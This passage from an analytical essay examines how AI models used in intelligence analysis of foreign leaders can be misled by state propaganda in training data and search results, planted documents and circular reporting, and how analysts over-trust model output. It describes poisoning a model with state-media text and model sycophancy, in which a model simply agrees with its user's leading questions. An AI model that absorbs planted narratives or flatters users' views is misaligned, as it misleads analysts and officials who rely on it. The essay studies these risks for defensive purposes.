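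The second route is bulk propaganda, which a model can absorb in training or retrieve when it searches the web. The best evidence on training comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents in a large public collection of training text matched media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. The researchers then gave an older open model, Llama 2, extra training on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

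Commercial models show a similar pattern. In a blind comparison of answers about Chinese leaders and institutions, human raters judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable than the English one 75.3 percent of the time. Models can score leaders' speeches more accurately in the original language, but asking general questions in that language may produce answers that repeat the leader's official portrayal. Waight and colleagues did not test whether more favourable answers lead to worse forecasts.

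The third way to deceive a model is to plant a deceptive document in the collection it searches. The document may be a forgery, or an article from a front organisation posing as a reputable one. Secret files are also vulnerable. Mulligan warns that paid informants can use language models to invent plausible reports for their case officers, and imagines an adversary hiding its real phone calls among ten times as many fakes. A model with only the transcripts might be unable to distinguish the real calls, though a human source might know which they were.

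### The Pravda network

Most public research on planted propaganda concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that shares its name with the Soviet newspaper. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the network's 150 domains published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots often repeated the network's false claims (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

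Other researchers have since run their own tests. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues repeatedly asked four chatbots the same 13 questions. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro used software to generate 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a study by the British think tank Demos of claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI deliberately chose subjects that pro-Kremlin sites cover and mainstream media mostly ignore.

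| Study | What counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Repeats a false claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Supports a Kremlin-linked false claim | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Aligns with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien | Endorses the front group's claims or treats them as legitimate | 16.6% |
| GDI | Repeats a contested or false claim, even with a caveat | 70–71% |

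Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. In GDI's test, Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral Large in 48 percent. Counting only the answers that presented the claim as true, the rates fall to about 20 and 34 percent. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. It is also unclear how much the Kremlin contributes to these rates. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots tested in January 2026 repeated more than 28 percent of false claims about the news in general.

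The choice of questions probably matters more. Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda sites in only 8 percent of answers, almost all of them responses to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. They attribute these links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is scarce, rather than to a successful campaign to manipulate the models, though they acknowledge that someone may create a void on purpose. The cause matters for deciding what to do about Russia, but it matters less to an analyst who has just received a false claim.

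For ordinary questions about Ukraine, Greene and Shapiro's low figure is the best guide, because they tested far more questions than anybody else. But leadership analysis often involves questions with little independent coverage. An analyst may want to know what a deputy minister in a small country thinks, and the only coverage may come from his own government. GDI's result is closer to that situation, although it rests on two models and 128 relevant answers from each.

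Leading questions can make a model more likely to draw on sources tied to a foreign government. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, tested 300 queries in five languages and found Kremlin-attributed sources in almost a quarter of answers to queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views, compared with just over 10 percent for neutral queries. An analyst who asks why a leader feels threatened, before establishing that he does, may make the same problem more likely.

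### Can models tell when people are lying?

Misleading speeches would be much less dangerous if models could recognise lies. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge 700 statements, about half of them lies. The statements came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court transcripts and interviews with students who denied cheating. Each model applied seven theories of deception, one at a time, with and without passages from the research literature.

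The models were right in 54.6 percent of 39,200 judgments, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The retrieved passages did not improve accuracy. The models leaned slightly towards belief, calling 58.3 percent of the statements truthful.

The choice of theory changed that lean. Models told to look for checkable details called only 32.2 percent of statements truthful, while those told that people are honest by default called 88.1 percent truthful. Accuracy ranged only from 50.9 to 58.8 percent. The theories changed how suspicious the models were much more than how well they told lies from truths. An agency that tells its model to be sceptical of a hostile leader may therefore get more accusations without catching proportionately more lies.

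If exactly half the statements were lies, the overall figures imply that the models flagged about 46 percent of the lies and 37 percent of the truths. At those rates, if 100 of a leader's 1,000 statements were lies, the models would flag about 46 of the lies and 334 of the 900 truths. A flag would raise the chance that a statement is a lie only from 10 to about 12 percent.

Earlier experiments found stronger biases, both toward judging statements true and toward judging them false. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that models called 67 to 99 percent of statements true, compared with 59 to 64 percent for people. But Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, describes an experiment in which a model correctly identified 85.8 percent of lies and only 19.5 percent of truths. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy would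 be about 53 percent, so the figure for lies could be misleading on its own.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that models also rely heavily on factual plausibility when judging whether a statement is honest. A model may therefore classify an honest minister who has his facts wrong as deceptive, and miss a liar who states only true facts but omits the important one. Leaders often deceive by omission or include lies in mostly true speeches. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), the best model reached 64 percent accuracy on statements with embedded lies, after special training for the task.

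Mulligan cites a system that reached 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory by analysing faces on video, but expects it to do worse in the field. None of these text experiments used statements by heads of state, who rehearse what they say and may have speechwriters.

### False corroboration

Analysts trust a report more when a second source supports it. False corroboration occurs when they count several reports as independent support even though the reports share one origin. The Pravda network makes this mistake easy. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the network produces no original content but republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources across many sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found its articles cited on Wikipedia, in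 posts on X and in chatbot answers. An analyst who found a claim in all three places might think she had three sources, even if all three relied on the same false report.

Copies are harder to spot when somebody disguises their origin. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July test that asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after treatment there. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. The story came from a fake Le Point video that pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread, so a reader would have seen a French source apparently confirming a Russian one.

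Blocking known propaganda sites may not help once a claim has spread. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to avoid, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 out of 34 to one, but Claude agreed with the claim about as often as before. This is what one would expect if other sites had already copied the claims, though 34 answers are too few to be sure.

AI tools can create false corroboration too. Suppose that an agency buys a summariser, a forecasting tool and a simulated leader from three companies, all built on the same base model. Each is right about a yes-or-no question 80 percent of the time, both answers seem equally likely beforehand, and all three tools agree:

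| Relationship between the answers | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| Independent | 98% |
| Identical half the time, otherwise independent | 86% |
| Always identical | 80% |

Three different base models would be a better check, but the models may have learned from the same text. Waight and colleagues gave several commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, and the models completed them correctly 3 to 10 percent of the time. The check works only to the extent that the models' errors differ.

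### When an assessment becomes its own source

A model can also end up corroborating its own claims. Suppose it drafts a profile saying a president "probably fears encirclement", and an analyst approves and files it. A month later, another analyst asks about the president's motives. The retrieval software finds the profile, and the model cites it as an agency assessment. The new paper may omit "probably". An allied service that receives the paper may then repeat the claim in its own report, which the agency may mistake for independent confirmation.

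If the model treats its previous assessment as a new report each month, its estimate can rise quickly without any new evidence. For example, if it starts with a 30 percent chance that the leader wants war, and counts each such report as twice as likely to appear if he does as if he doesn't, its estimate will rise to 46, 63 and then 77 percent. If a planted story caused the first estimate, the story will keep distorting later ones after it has disappeared from the web.

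Circular reporting occurs when several reports that repeat one source are mistaken for independent confirmation. Human analysts also cite old assessments, and have long known about this risk. A language model can repeat old assessments in hundreds of papers a day, and its rewording makes their common origin harder to recognise. No public account shows this happening in an intelligence agency, but the conditions for it are common. Robert Dover, an intelligence scholar at the University of Hull, notes in an article for Centrum Balticum that an analyst's dialogue with a model can affect the model's later assessments, and he wants a testable record of every step.

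### Analysts get fooled too

Human analysts do not set a very high standard for detecting deception. Egypt and Syria fooled two of the world's best-resourced intelligence communities when no AI was involved. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) cites research showing that ordinary people detect lies no better than chance, although people using structured methods can reach about 70 percent accuracy.

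Models also have advantages against planted stories. In NPR's test, six popular chatbots answered 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, and debunked them about three-quarters of the time. Pages of ordinary search results left the falsehoods unchallenged more often. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In GDI's test, Claude traced every report that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye to the Russian defence ministry and reported finding no independent confirmation. An analyst should want to know where a report came from and whether it has been confirmed, and a model can check this across languages she doesn't read. But Mistral's answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating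 it as a fact, so one good answer doesn't show that a model will flag a poorly sourced claim next time.

Searching for inconsistencies works best against careless deception. A competent adversary makes its planted reports agree with one another, while honest witnesses often disagree about dates and details, so a model that gives more weight to consistent accounts could favor the false one. When a false story fools one analyst, another may object, but the story may fool both if they use the same model.

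In the Egyptian case, spotting an anomaly did not prevent the misjudgment. In the CIA's daily briefing for 5 October 1973, quoted by Tablet magazine, analysts noted that Egypt's exercises seemed larger and more realistic than earlier ones, but still concluded that they "do not appear to be preparations for an offensive against Israel". A model might have drawn their attention to the difference sooner. But if it had learned about Egypt from the reports and newspapers of the time, its training data would have included many claims that Sadat was too weak to attack.

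## Automation bias among analysts and the officials they serve

A planted story or an invented motive does harm only if somebody accepts it. Agencies usually say that a person will check the model's work, so the risk depends largely on how well people check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, or to miss what the system doesn't flag.

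### Two errors and their neighbours

An error of commission is accepting wrong output, as when an analyst repeats a model's claim that a president has given up a border province, although the transcript in front of her shows the opposite. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a model might select the 80 most promising of the morning's 400 reports and leave out the one in which a general cancels his daughter's wedding, so the analyst never opens it. Omissions are harder to study afterwards because nobody knows which reports she would have read without the model.

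Complacency is a lapse of attention. An analyst stops checking summaries because the last fifty were fine, which does no damage until the model makes a mistake. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or idea one sees. An analyst who sees a forecast of 70 percent may settle on 60 when she would otherwise have said 40, but a colleague's guess could have had the same effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on computer-aided pathology, describes a common measure of automation bias, which counts the cases in which people change a correct first judgment after receiving wrong advice. To show that the automation caused the change, researchers also need to give people the same advice from a human.

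Relying on a system is not a bias if the system has proved reliable. Someone who follows a translation tool that is right 99 times in 100 is behaving sensibly, even the one time it is wrong. Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of automated advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

People have died both when operators trusted automated systems too much and when they trusted them too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification failed, and operators habitually left the system on its automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give an example of too little trust. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct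 identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down.

### When the model agrees too easily

An analyst may agree with a model because of automation bias, or the model may agree with the analyst because of sycophancy, its tendency to lean towards its user's view. In both cases, the agreement can be mistaken for an independent second opinion.

Suppose an analyst who believes a troop build-up is a bluff asks the model, "Isn't this mostly for show?" and gets five good reasons why it is. Her colleague, who expects an invasion, asks a question that leans the other way and gets five good reasons to expect one. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* quotes a February 2026 Princeton paper, which found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected people much as one-sided evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth."

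A calculation shows how little such agreement is worth. Suppose the analyst has a 60 percent chance of being right. A sycophantic model agrees with her 90 percent of the time when she is right and 70 percent of the time when she is wrong. If it agrees, the chance that she is right rises to

$$\frac{0.90\times0.60}{0.90\times0.60+0.70\times0.40}=0.66$$

If an analyst has a 60 percent chance of being right about a leader's intentions, agreement from an independent colleague who is right 80 percent of the time raises that chance to 86 percent. She will be far too confident if she gives a sycophantic model's agreement the same weight. She should pay more attention when the model disagrees, because that lowers her chance of being right to 33 percent.

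Sycophancy also complicates the usual advice that analysts form their own view before consulting a model. Doing so protects them against anchoring on the model's answer, but if they then tell the model their view, it may simply agree. When a model simulates a leader, sycophancy could add to persona drift and make the simulated leader too open to compromise.

### Soldiers, cadets and wrong advice

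No published experiment appears to have tested how much intelligence analysts rely on a language model when judging a foreign leader's intentions. The closest evidence comes from soldiers and future officers doing other tasks.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by a few features, then classified ten aircraft with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, the researchers showed them a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and said it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants could then change their answer.

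People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners. But their measure counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so it shows how much people relied on the AI, not how often they switched to a wrong answer because of it.

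In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see every feature they needed:

| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
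| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the most useful because it excludes the rounds in which the AI was right and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. By that measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

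Kahn and colleagues treat the third row as a sign of algorithm aversion, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. The figure is probably much too high. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the researchers counted 516. They therefore seem to have included rounds in which a cadet had already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

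The reason for the cadets' advantage is unclear because the two groups differed in several ways. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decisions, but these cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against 52 percent for the public. On balance, the young members of the public agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the cadets disagreed. The public took the test in 2022, mostly outside the US.

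Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, so the cadets' extra trust in it was unjustified. An agency that buys a model relying on the seller's tests could make the same mistake.

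The experiment did not measure errors of omission, and identifying an aircraft is very different from assessing a president. A German study is closer to analysts' daily work. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave soldiers on an intelligence degree course 50 news articles and half an hour to brief a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. Western governments blamed the Syrian air force, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that conventional bombs had hit a rebel store of gas. Fourteen soldiers had a tool that answered questions, summarised articles and marked names and places, and fifteen had only a keyword search.

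The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, and those without it scored 11.5. The soldiers with AI also gave probability estimates closer to those of seven experienced military analysts, who had no AI and took almost four hours on average. The gains came mainly from questions with short factual answers, such as the number of people injured. On questions that needed an argument, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

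Nitzl and colleagues used the experts' answers as the correct ones, so a high score means agreement with experts. They planted no errors in the AI's output, so the study can show the value of AI help under time pressure but not whether the soldiers would have noticed errors. The study had only 29 participants, which makes the results for individual questions imprecise. One of the four researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

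### Puzzles, film trivia and company reports

Researchers in other fields have planted errors in AI answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. At the Wharton School, they gave people reasoning puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, which followed hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the intuitive one to others.

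In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71 percent when its answer was right and 32 percent when it was wrong. When people consulted the AI and got a wrong answer, they followed it 80 percent of the time. GPT-4o's age hardly matters here because the researchers controlled its mistakes.

The AI was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it did slightly better overall than people without it. However, they were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for the others, and their confidence did not fall significantly when the AI happened to give them more wrong answers.

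In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people, mostly in the US, about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 percent.

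In the groups with no money at stake, people without AI answered correctly 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.2 percent for those with AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 with AI. The AI therefore led some people to give up answers they knew or could have worked out, in addition to encouraging people to guess when they had no idea.

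Paying people ten cents for each right answer and taking ten cents for each wrong one helped only a little. When a reminder of the stakes appeared beside every question, people with AI declined to answer 8 percent of questions, compared with 41 percent for people without it. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. But the questions were film trivia, a subject on which it is easy to trust a machine, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test a model that is usually right.

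In a third experiment, people checked suggestions one at a time, much as an analyst might check a model's labels on a speech. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people whether an "AI" had copied the right greenhouse gas figure from a company's table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* correctly cites the study as evidence that people correct fewer mistakes when correcting takes effort, but people who had to type in the right figure also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no lower.

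Attitudes seem to have mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who liked AI missed more of its errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, and neither did showing people three wrong suggestions at the start. People caught about 82 percent of misspelt figures, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission.

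Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied 46,853 company-report pairs from US financial analysts before and after the data service FactSet added an AI assistant in December 2023. In the version revised in September 2026, they found that reports citing FactSet used 26 percent more sources and covered 24 percent more topics after the change, and that analysts produced them faster. But these analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts, by 0.157 standard deviations. If errors follow a bell curve, that is roughly a fall from the 50th percentile to the 44th. Xue and colleagues had earlier reported a 59 percent rise in forecast errors, which the revised abstract no longer includes.

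The decline was concentrated among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. A simple statistical model that used the same information showed no decline, so Xue and colleagues blame the analysts' limited attention and not the quality of the AI's information. If they are right, the problem is overload and not automation bias, since nobody had to believe a wrong answer. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers could see which reports cited FactSet but not who had used the assistant. Still, this study comes closer than the others to the situation of an overworked professional writing real forecasts, and it suggests that a tool can improve other parts of a report without improving the judgment.

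Online experiments with ordinary people may not predict how analysts behave. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many experiments that found automation bias used paid online workers who knew little about the task and had reason to finish quickly. Three studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker signs of the bias, and four others with experts found none. The cadets' results fit this pattern. Trained analysts are therefore unlikely to follow 80 percent of a model's wrong answers, at least where they can check those answers.

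### What checking is worth

An invented example shows why even careless checking can look good. A model answers yes-or-no questions and errs in 15 percent of cases. One analyst catches 60 percent of its errors but wrongly overrides 5 percent of its correct answers. A second analyst catches only 20 percent of the errors and overrides 1 percent of the correct answers. If $e$ is the model's error rate, $c$ the share of errors that the analyst catches and $w$ the share of correct answers that she spoils, the final error rate is

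$$e(1-c)+(1-e)w$$

The first analyst's overall error rate is 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.05, or 10.25 percent. The second's is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.01, or 12.85 percent. Both do much better than an analyst who errs 25 percent of the time without the model. Someone who looked only at these overall rates would give everyone the model and worry little about automation bias.

The totals depend heavily on how often the model errs:

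| Model's error rate | Accept everything | Catch 60%, spoil 5% | Catch 20%, spoil 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6.75% | 4.95% |
| 15% | 15% | 10.25% | 12.85% |
| 40% | 40% | 19% | 32.6% |

The first analyst's checking does more harm than good if the model errs less than 7.7 percent of the time. If the model is bad, the second analyst lets most of its errors through. Neither can decide how much to distrust the model without knowing its error rate on the kind of question she is working on, and a rate averaged over easy questions may be badly wrong for a hard one.

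The example treats all errors as equally serious, although a missed invasion matters far more than a wrong guess about a summit. It also assumes that analysts' habits stay the same when the model improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People may therefore become worse at catching a model's mistakes as it makes fewer of them.

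The most important omission is that colleagues may share the model's errors. If three unaided analysts each err 25 percent of the time, independently, all three will be wrong on 1.6 percent of questions. If all three use the same model and check it as carelessly as the second analyst, they will all be wrong on about 7.7 percent. Each analyst's error rate would fall by almost half, but all three would be nearly five times as likely to be wrong together. Analysts also share mistakes without AI, as Israeli intelligence did in 1973, so the true increase would be smaller. But an agency that measured only individual accuracy would not detect it.

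### Why intentions are a hard case

The experiments offer some hope that people can learn to check AI answers better. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback on each one rejected 42 percent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent without payment or feedback. An analyst assessing a leader has no comparable payment or feedback. She may wait a year to find out whether he closes the border. Even then, the outcome may not show whether she judged his intention correctly, as was the case after Joe Biden's call to Vladimir Putin in April 2021.

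The analyst also has less to check against than the West Point cadets, who could compare the recommendation with the shape of a wing. She has no such guide to a president's motive. The 31 percent catch rate in the greenhouse gas experiment is more relevant to her work than the 82 percent rate for misspelt figures, because spotting a bad claim about a motive takes understanding of the subject. Her own catch rate may be even lower, since the emissions tables had a right answer.

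A crisis also leaves less time, but it is not clear that time pressure increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes earlier findings as mixed. Shaw and Nave found that people given 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice 72 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for people without a limit. Both groups of German soldiers worked under time pressure, and those with AI did better. A fast summary could well be most useful in the first hour of a crisis, provided somebody later reads the sources.

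The film experiment may matter most for judgments about intention. Often the accurate answer to "Will he attack?" is that he has not decided yet, or that nobody outside his office knows. This is harder to say when a model has offered an answer, and harder still when a simulated leader has. An analyst can learn something when a real president avoids a question. If a virtual president says "I have no plans to cross the river," the sentence sounds like testimony but contains no new information about the real man.

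Analysts have good reasons to value first-hand contact, as Jerrold Post's team did before Camp David. Someone who has spent an hour arguing with a simulated Begin may come away with a similar feeling of having met him. A month later, they may remember his stubbornness about a legal phrase but forget that a program wrote it. This danger is an inference from how people treat advice and conversation. None of the experiments here compared a simulated leader with the same forecast in plain prose, though such a comparison would be inexpensive.

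One objection to these concerns is that intelligence analysts are unusually hard to fool, because their job is to doubt sources, and colleagues and editors challenge their drafts. The results for experts and cadets give this objection some support. It is strongest for claims that can be checked against a document, since analysts habitually ask for the source and will catch many mistakes that way. But experience with unreliable informants does not teach analysts to recognize when a model has misjudged a leader's motives, so the objection is weaker there.

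### From the analyst's desk to the minister's

A president or minister usually sees an assessment that an analyst has written or edited, but a model may have helped to draft the key judgments, as the CIA plans to have models do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted both their text and their opinions towards the views it suggested. An analyst who began with a model's draft may therefore come to believe its judgments and defend them sincerely when a minister questions her.

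An assessment's confidence level could also mislead the official reading it. If a model's fluent answer makes analysts feel surer than the evidence warrants, as it did the people solving puzzles, they will raise some judgments from "moderate" to "high" confidence without any new source. The results from the German soldiers are evidence against this, since those with AI gave better answers but reported no more confidence than the others, perhaps because they had to rate the quality of their sources.

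In 2024 Britain's Alan Turing Institute published *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. The researchers spoke to people in the agencies and elsewhere in government, and concluded that AI can worsen familiar problems such as bias and uncertainty, and makes it harder for analysts to evaluate and explain the limits of what they report. The second problem matters most to officials, because they depend on analysts to tell them how far to trust a judgment. An analyst who doesn't know how much of a judgment rests on the model can't warn them about it.

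Officials may also trust AI too little. A minister may dismiss a correct warning because a model contributed to it. In a loose parallel from financial markets, Xue and colleagues found that the reports associated with FactSet's AI generated 21 percent less abnormal trading than the sample average. They suggest that readers, like the analysts, had trouble with more conflicting signals. A president with ten minutes to read might likewise get less from an assessment with 26 percent more sources.

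Some officials will skip the analyst and ask a chatbot themselves, which makes its sycophancy a political problem. A minister who dislikes an assessment could ask, "Isn't the agency exaggerating?", get a well-written answer that agrees, and arrive at the meeting with what seems to be an independent opinion. Human advisers have always told leaders what they wanted to hear, but a minister usually knows which ones do this and what they hope to gain.

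Automation bias can also begin with a manager's rule. Kahn and colleagues warn that a military organisation may instruct its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An intelligence agency could have the same effect by setting a deadline that leaves analysts five minutes to review a model's draft. If an analyst then misses an error, the fault lies mainly with whoever set the deadline, and training her about cognitive bias won't give her the time she needs to check the draft.

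### Losing the skill to object

All these checks depend on people who could do the work without the model. Junior analysts have traditionally learned by doing the dull parts of that work. An analyst who has summarised two hundred of a foreign minister's speeches knows how the minister usually talks about a neighbouring country, and notices when he stops using the word "brother". If a model writes the summaries, the analyst may know what the minister said in each speech but miss anything unusual about it.

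No public study measures automation bias among intelligence analysts. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who regularly followed an AI's recommendations during endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites an older experiment in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change their diagnosis when a computer disagreed. Junior analysts may therefore be the most likely to accept a model's errors and to miss out on the practice that would help them resist those errors.

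Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on new technology, told Defense One that officers need to remain able to critique what AI shows them. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to maintain users' skills, or even monitoring the effects of its AI tools. In the same article, computer scientist Morteza Dehghani suggested that models' tendency towards tidy step-by-step reasoning could discourage even experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions.

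Loss of skill would be hard to see in the results. Suppose that the more careful analyst in the invented example, who catches 60 percent of the model's errors, is replaced after some years by one who catches only 40 percent. When the model errs 15 percent of the time, the final error rate rises only from 10.25 to 13.25 percent, still far below the old unaided analyst's 25 percent. On unfamiliar questions, where the model errs 40 percent of the time, the final error rate rises from 19 to 27 percent. Such questions arise when a new leader takes power or a government suddenly breaks with past policy, which is when the officials assessing it most need someone to object.

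Using models need not erode analysts' skills. A junior analyst who challenges a model's explanation of why a minister changed his wording could learn faster than one who copies out the speech, and some of the old summarising taught very little after the first fifty summaries. Models may also let analysts follow small countries that their agency would otherwise ignore, where they have no existing skill to lose. The risk is greatest where an agency has only a few people who know a leader well and stops training their replacements because the models' summaries still look good.

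## Safeguards in analytic practice, and the evidence that they work

If agencies have fewer people who can spot a model's mistakes unaided, they will depend more on procedures that expose those mistakes. US agencies already have procedures for catching analysts' errors. After the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress passed a law that led to common standards for analysis, which the agencies first adopted in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. ICD 203 is binding, as is ICD 505, which covers AI. A third document, on citing sources, is an official standard, though an official who promoted it has described it as guidance. Individual analysts and researchers have proposed further checks, which no agency has to adopt.

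### Nine standards and one sentence

Suppose an analyst asks a simulated president whether he will send his army across the river on his country's border. The model answers, "I will not cross the river before spring, because my generals doubt that the bridges will hold." Analysts must apply nine tradecraft standards to their finished products, and one who pasted this sentence into a report would break most of them:

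| Standard | What analysts must do | The simulated president's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality of sources, data and methods | Gives no source for the generals' doubts |
| 2. Uncertainty | State and explain likelihood and confidence | Leaves no room for doubt |
| 3. Evidence and judgment | Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Mixes all three |
| 4. Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations | Offers none |
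| 5. Relevance | Address what the reader needs to know | Answers a question that matters |
| 6. Argument | Support a clear message with evidence and reasoning | Is clear but has no evidence |
| 7. Change | Explain how the judgment compares with earlier ones | Ignores last month's assessment |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the best judgment possible, clearly enough to check | Can be checked in spring |
| 9. Visuals | Use graphics where they help | Needs none |

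The real president never said this. The generals' doubts may come from a real cable, in which case the analyst should find it, judge its source and cite it. They may also come from an old newspaper article, or the model may have invented them. The first standard covers methods as well as sources, and *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) suggests that it is broad enough to include a note on what an AI tool contributed. McMahon, a US government analyst who wrote the paper at Harvard's Belfer Center, adds that analysts may not always know what AI contributed, because it also sorts and searches the data that reaches them.

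To meet the third standard, the analyst has to separate the information in the sentence from the assumptions and judgments. The generals' doubts about the bridges are information if a source reported them, while the claim that the president will wait is a judgment. The word "because" implies an unstated assumption that he knows about the doubts and will act on them. ICD 203 requires analysts to state any assumption that serves as the "linchpin" of an argument and explain what follows if it is wrong. The European officials who doubted that Vladimir Putin would invade Ukraine relied on a linchpin assumption that he knew his force was too small.

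The sentence also ignores other explanations. The generals may not have told the president about the bridges, or he may be undecided. He may be planning to use floating bridges instead. A better version might read:

> The president is unlikely to order troops across the river before spring. A general told our attaché in November that two bridges cannot carry tanks, and we assume the president knows this and would wait for repairs. Our confidence is low because we have no reporting on his plans. He may instead be waiting for floating bridges, and their arrival at the river would change our judgment.

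The new paragraph relies on an attaché's report and on reasoning the reader can challenge, so it doesn't need the simulated president. The simulation may still have been useful if it prompted the analyst to ask about bridges.

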